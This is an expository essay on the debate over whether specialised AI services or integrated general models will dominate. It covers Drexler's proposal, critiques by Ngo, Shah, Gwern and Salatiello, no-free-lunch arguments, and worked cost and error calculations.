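*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, was one of the early replies. Ngo broadly agrees that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, but he doubts that they will stay competitive once such a system exists.

His counterexample is writing the reply, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. This impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding such ideas, or how one that understood them would work with another that wrote essays.

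Ngo concedes that a general system may still be modular inside. He objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it interacts with the others. He argues that people aren't smart enough to know which internal structures work best, so a system that learns its own will outcompete one that people design. If any part that did useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and being made of services would no longer make a system safer.

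He also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, merging the services is probably more efficient, especially if the merged system can learn new tasks as quickly as a person can.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Drexler allows distinct components to be deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people can choose and understand the interfaces without losing much performance. Language-model agents have made this easier than Ngo expected in one respect. They pass each other notes in ordinary language, so people can read them, and no engineer had to design a format for every kind of message. But ordinary language may not be the best medium for them, since two copies of a model might lose less information by exchanging their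 internal activity directly.

### What end-to-end training can change

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, based his objection on the record of deep learning. In vision and language, and increasingly in robotics, networks trained end to end had replaced systems that people had built from separate stages. He expected the same elsewhere, arguing that for any particular task, a well-integrated system will outperform a modular one once it has enough data, computing power and capacity.

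It helps to see how this works in a system with two stages. Suppose the first stage turns a customer's voice message into a written message $m$, and the second decides how urgent it is. An engineer who trains the first stage to produce accurate transcripts will get a stage that discards the tone of voice, and the second stage can't recover it. In end-to-end training, the correction to a weight $w$ in the first stage depends on the final error $L$ through the message:

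$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}.$$

If a trace of anger in $m$ would make the second stage more accurate, training will push the first stage to include it. This requires $m$ to be a list of numbers that can change gradually, which ordinary text isn't. Both stages can remain, and the channel between them can stay as narrow as before. End-to-end training therefore doesn't rule out modules or even information barriers, but the engineer no longer chooses what crosses the barrier, and the resulting message is usually harder for people to read.

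Drexler answered that the successes of end-to-end training came from systems with a single purpose, not a thousand different uses. He thought that skills such as chemical synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning had few direct links to one another. Shah suspected that the links seem sparse only because people can't hold enough in mind to use them. He had noticed that academics who work across two fields sometimes make contributions that more experienced specialists miss.

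Shah accepted that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in training. He later said that a structured system also does better when there is little data and computing power, and that an integrated system needs more of both to overtake it on harder tasks. In his view, the hardest tasks that people can automate at any given time will need a structured system, but integrated systems will take over those tasks within a few years. The experiments on agent teams are compatible with this view but can't confirm it, because they mostly hold the tasks fixed.

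### Advice and action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against a different division, between an AI that only gives advice and the people who act on it. He argues that systems that act for themselves will be both faster and more intelligent than those that only advise.

The argument from speed uses Amdahl's law. If one step takes a share $h$ of the total time and stays as slow as it was, while everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes

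$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

times faster. When a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In chess games between teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and eventually many losses came from human errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

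The same formula applies to handoffs between AI specialists. If handoffs take 10% of a project's time and don't get faster, better specialists can speed the project up by at most a factor of ten. But an AI that thinks faster also writes and reads notes faster, so its handoffs should speed up too. The argument therefore counts mainly against handoffs that involve a person.

Gwern's argument from intelligence begins with a short proof that a system able to act should do at least as well as one that only advises, because it can also refrain from acting. The proof assumes an ideal learner, as does the proof that free information never hurts on average. Gwern adds that the system needs enough data to learn when not to act.

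His more practical point is that a learner does better if it can choose what to look at next. A doctor who can order a blood test will diagnose more accurately than one who has only the existing file, and a medical trial that responds to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan. A network of specialists can also choose what to look at next, and it can act without waiting for human approval. But its interfaces have to carry requests as well as results, so that the module making a prediction can request the measurement it lacks.

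### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Salatiello argues for specialists using the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s. Every learner needs some built-in assumptions (inductive biases) to generalise from examples it has seen to those it hasn't. According to Salatiello, the theorem suggests that no set of assumptions suits every problem. He infers that good assumptions are specific to a problem, and that researchers should therefore build problem-specific modules instead of one monolithic architecture.

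A small example shows what the theorem covers. Suppose a learner knows whether each of two mushrooms is poisonous and has to say whether a third is. Of the eight possible sets of answers for the three mushrooms, two agree with what the learner knows, and these two differ only on the third. If all eight are equally likely, the learner will be right about the third mushroom half the time, whatever method it uses. The same holds for any number of mushrooms, whether or not they look alike.

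*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the no free lunch theorem to argue against general-purpose algorithms, and attributes this argument to the assumption that every set of answers is equally likely. Under that assumption, the examples a learner has seen contain no evidence about the rest, so specialists could not learn anything either.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make the same objection more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a random string of $n$ bits,

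$$P\big[K(x)\le n-k\big]\le 2^{\,1-k},$$

so at most about 1 in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The answers in real datasets typically compress by far more than that, which means that they come from a tiny and unusually orderly corner of all the possibilities. A learner that prefers simple answers can then do well on many problems that seem to have nothing in common.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and gave the pictures to networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure for such networks to exploit. Even so, they proved limits on the networks' error rates that accounted for most of the networks' actual performance on new rows. They also found that language models prefer simple number sequences,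 even before training.

The experiment shows that the need for specialised architectures doesn't follow from the theorem. It doesn't show that a network designed for photographs handles tables as well as a method designed for them. It is also better evidence for a general way of learning than for a general model, because a separate network can learn each table.

A stronger version of the theorem needs no averaging. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some tasks at which other learners succeed. For example, if a program predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, someone who knows how it works can build the string by always writing the opposite of its next guess. The program will then be wrong every time, but a second program that runs the first and reverses its guesses will be right every time.

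The theorem proves that no learner is best at everything, but it applies equally to a collection of specialists. The specialists and the rule for choosing among them together form a learner, and someone who knows the rule can construct a string that defeats it. If the theorem were a reason to give up on one large network, it would be an equally good reason to give up on Salatiello's modules.

Choosing the right specialist for a problem doesn't need a human expert either. Suppose a program tries $M$ models on $n$ examples that it has kept aside. With probability $1-\delta$, the true error rate of whichever model it picks will exceed the measured rate by no more than

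$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, this margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single model and 2.2 points for the best of a thousand. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that better accuracy quickly makes up for the wider margin. One program could therefore contain a thousand specialists and pick among them automatically, and whether to call it one system or many would be partly a matter of taste.

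### How language models changed the dispute

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. It and its successors learn from an objective that he hadn't considered, which is to predict the next piece of text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_T$, the training error is

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\,(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A French letter with its translation, a proof and a commented program all contribute to this sum in the same unit. Nobody has to decide how many points in one game are worth a point in another.

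This largely answers Drexler's question about what the input, output and objective of a general system could be, at least for tasks that people can put into words. It answers the question less well for driving a car. When developers later train the system on tasks and ratings, they again have to balance many separate measures of success.

In 2023 Drexler revised parts of the report. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that a single general technology had turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex, though he didn't consider the argument refuted. He still expected the leading applications to combine several models, and he saw no good reason to build one powerful agent instead of many with focused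 roles.

By 2023 he had also concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill specialised roles. A model that already knows a lot about language and the world may need only an instruction or a little further training to become a useful medical assistant. The 2019 report had instead described general ability as the result of combining specialists.

Some readers thought that overlooking such models was a more serious gap than his revision suggested, because they change the economics of automation. Suppose that training a system from scratch for one task costs \$10 million, while a general model costs \$1 billion to train and \$100,000 to adapt to each task. The general model is then cheaper if there are more than about 100 tasks. After that, each additional task costs a hundredth as much as it would from scratch, so many tasks that were too small to justify their own system become worth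 automating all at once. These figures are invented, but whenever the shared cost is large and adaptation costs are small, a wider range of tasks makes shared learning more attractive.

Even the small additions often take the form of modules. Salatiello describes adapters, which are small networks that engineers insert between the layers of a trained model while leaving the original weights alone. If $l(x)$ is what a layer normally passes on, a simple adapter $f$ changes it to

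$$l(x)+f(x).$$

Researchers have trained one adapter for a language and another for a task, then combined them to do the task in that language. Because the original weights don't change, learning a new task this way can't damage performance on old ones, as often happens when a network learns tasks one after another. Protecting weights from being overwritten is a good reason to keep the adapters separate, but it doesn't require withholding any information from them.

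### The recent case for specialists

Despite the success of general models, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that an AI used for protein folding shouldn't also be used to fold laundry. They argue that even human intelligence is specialised, and that people don't notice how many tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess brilliantly by human standards, but ordinary computers beat him easily.

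Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this view of human intelligence in 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Both points can be true, and neither determines how a general system should be organised internally.

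Their main argument is that a system that divides fixed resources among more tasks has less for each, and in the limit nothing. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, which experience with language models calls into question. They accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that tasks can also compete for space in a network or require opposite changes to its weights. Researchers call this negative transfer.

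A simple case shows when it happens. Suppose two tasks each come down to estimating one number from $n$ noisy examples. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two true numbers differ by $d$. A specialist for each task has an average squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. A shared estimate uses twice as many examples but lands between the two numbers, so its average squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{d^2}{4}.$$

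Sharing is better if $d^2<2\sigma^2/n$. For example, when the numbers differ by a fifth of the noise, sharing helps with fewer than 50 examples per task and hurts with more. Specialists should therefore be most likely to outperform a shared system on tasks with plenty of their own data and little in common with other tasks.

A large network can avoid some of this conflict if its input indicates which task it is doing. It can then share what the tasks have in common and use separate weights for the rest, as long as it has enough weights. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar concession, writing that a system that folds both proteins and laundry could match the protein specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by sending different tasks to different sub-networks. Ngo had also allowed for modules inside a general system, so the two sides could be describing the same design.

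Their best example of a specialist is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and far surpassed earlier methods. It is strong evidence that concentrating on one scientific problem can work well. But they don't compare it with a general model that had the same protein data and computing power, so the example doesn't show how much of the success came from leaving everything else out. They agree that built-in expert knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows, but argue that a system still benefits from concentrating on proteins even if its designers know little about them.

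### Comparing them at equal cost

Neither Drexler and his early critics nor Goldfeder and colleagues settle the matter by comparing the two approaches with equal resources, and it isn't obvious what should be held equal. If a specialist and a general model have the same training budget and are tested only on the specialist's task, the general model has used most of its budget on things that aren't tested. If the test covers a thousand tasks, the specialists have to share the budget.

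The cost of running the models can also reverse the result. In the earlier example, suppose that the general model exists already and uses 1 cent of computing per request, while a small specialist uses a tenth of a cent. Training the specialist from scratch costs \$9.9 million more than adapting the general model and saves 0.9 cents per request, so it pays off after

$$\frac{\$9{,}900{,}000}{\$0.009}=1.1\text{ billion requests}.$$

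A popular translation service could reach that number, but a tool for reading medieval land deeds never will. Training a small model on the general model's answers is a cheaper way to get a specialist. If this cost \$500,000, the specialist would pay off after about 44 million requests. The lower cost of running a small model is therefore a lasting reason to build specialists, but it favours those that get most of their abilities from a general model.

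The results for the EMO mixture of experts support the same conclusion, since a group of its experts did better alone after extra training than the full model. But the group had learned its basic skills as part of the full model, so this is evidence for specialising after general training, not for training specialists separately from the start.

Goldfeder and colleagues also want systems to learn general knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data, because this knowledge lets a system adapt quickly to a new task. They propose judging AI by how quickly it adapts instead of by a list of skills. They argue for using specialists, but these specialists rely on broad learning beforehand.

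### Learning together and running apart

Much of the dispute treats learning and working as one activity, as they are in people. A person has to learn a skill before using it, and can't copy it from somebody else. Drexler points out that teaching children elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year, while a machine can acquire a skill by downloading software.

His own account of self-driving cars separates the two. Suppose a hazard turns up once in 100,000 hours of driving. One car driving nonstop would take over eleven years to meet it, but a fleet of 100,000 would meet it about once an hour. If the cars send their experience to one place, the developers can train a single improved driver, test it and copy it to every car. With $N$ cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time, and each car's share of the training cost is also $1/N$, so a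 car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete.

This weakens his argument from human organisations. They have to divide labour because one person can't be in two places at once, and neither can one running copy of a model. But they also have to divide knowledge, because people can't copy it from each other. A company of AI agents could give every agent the whole company's expertise and still put one in charge of the accounts and another in charge of the boilers.

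Copying also makes general training look less energy-intensive. Salatiello cites an estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 3.15 for running a human brain for 18 years. He takes this gap in efficiency as a reason to borrow the brain's modular organisation. But the training happens only once, and across 409 copies, the energy per copy is about the same as the brain's. A model that serves millions of people uses much less training energy per user.

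Shared training supports the integrated view, since lessons from every task can end up in the same weights. Running copies of the model separately produces something close to the world Drexler described, with many bounded systems in different roles, each with only part of the current information. The barriers between copies cover only recent information. The copies specialise because they receive different instructions and documents, and they could exchange roles if these were swapped.

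Breadth does give a system one reason to use only part of its knowledge at a time. The more it knows, the smaller the share that matters for any one request, and the more computation it saves by using only that share. This is why a mixture of experts runs only a few of its sub-networks for each token. But the unused knowledge is still within reach, because the router can call on other experts for the next token.

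The balance could shift towards specialists if copies of a system kept updating their weights after release. A hospital's copy would then learn from its patients and a law firm's copy from its cases. Pooling what they learned would improve both copies, by Drexler's reasoning about cars. But the hospital and the law firm might well refuse, because what their copies learned would include confidential information. If they did, the copies would gradually become specialists with separate knowledge.
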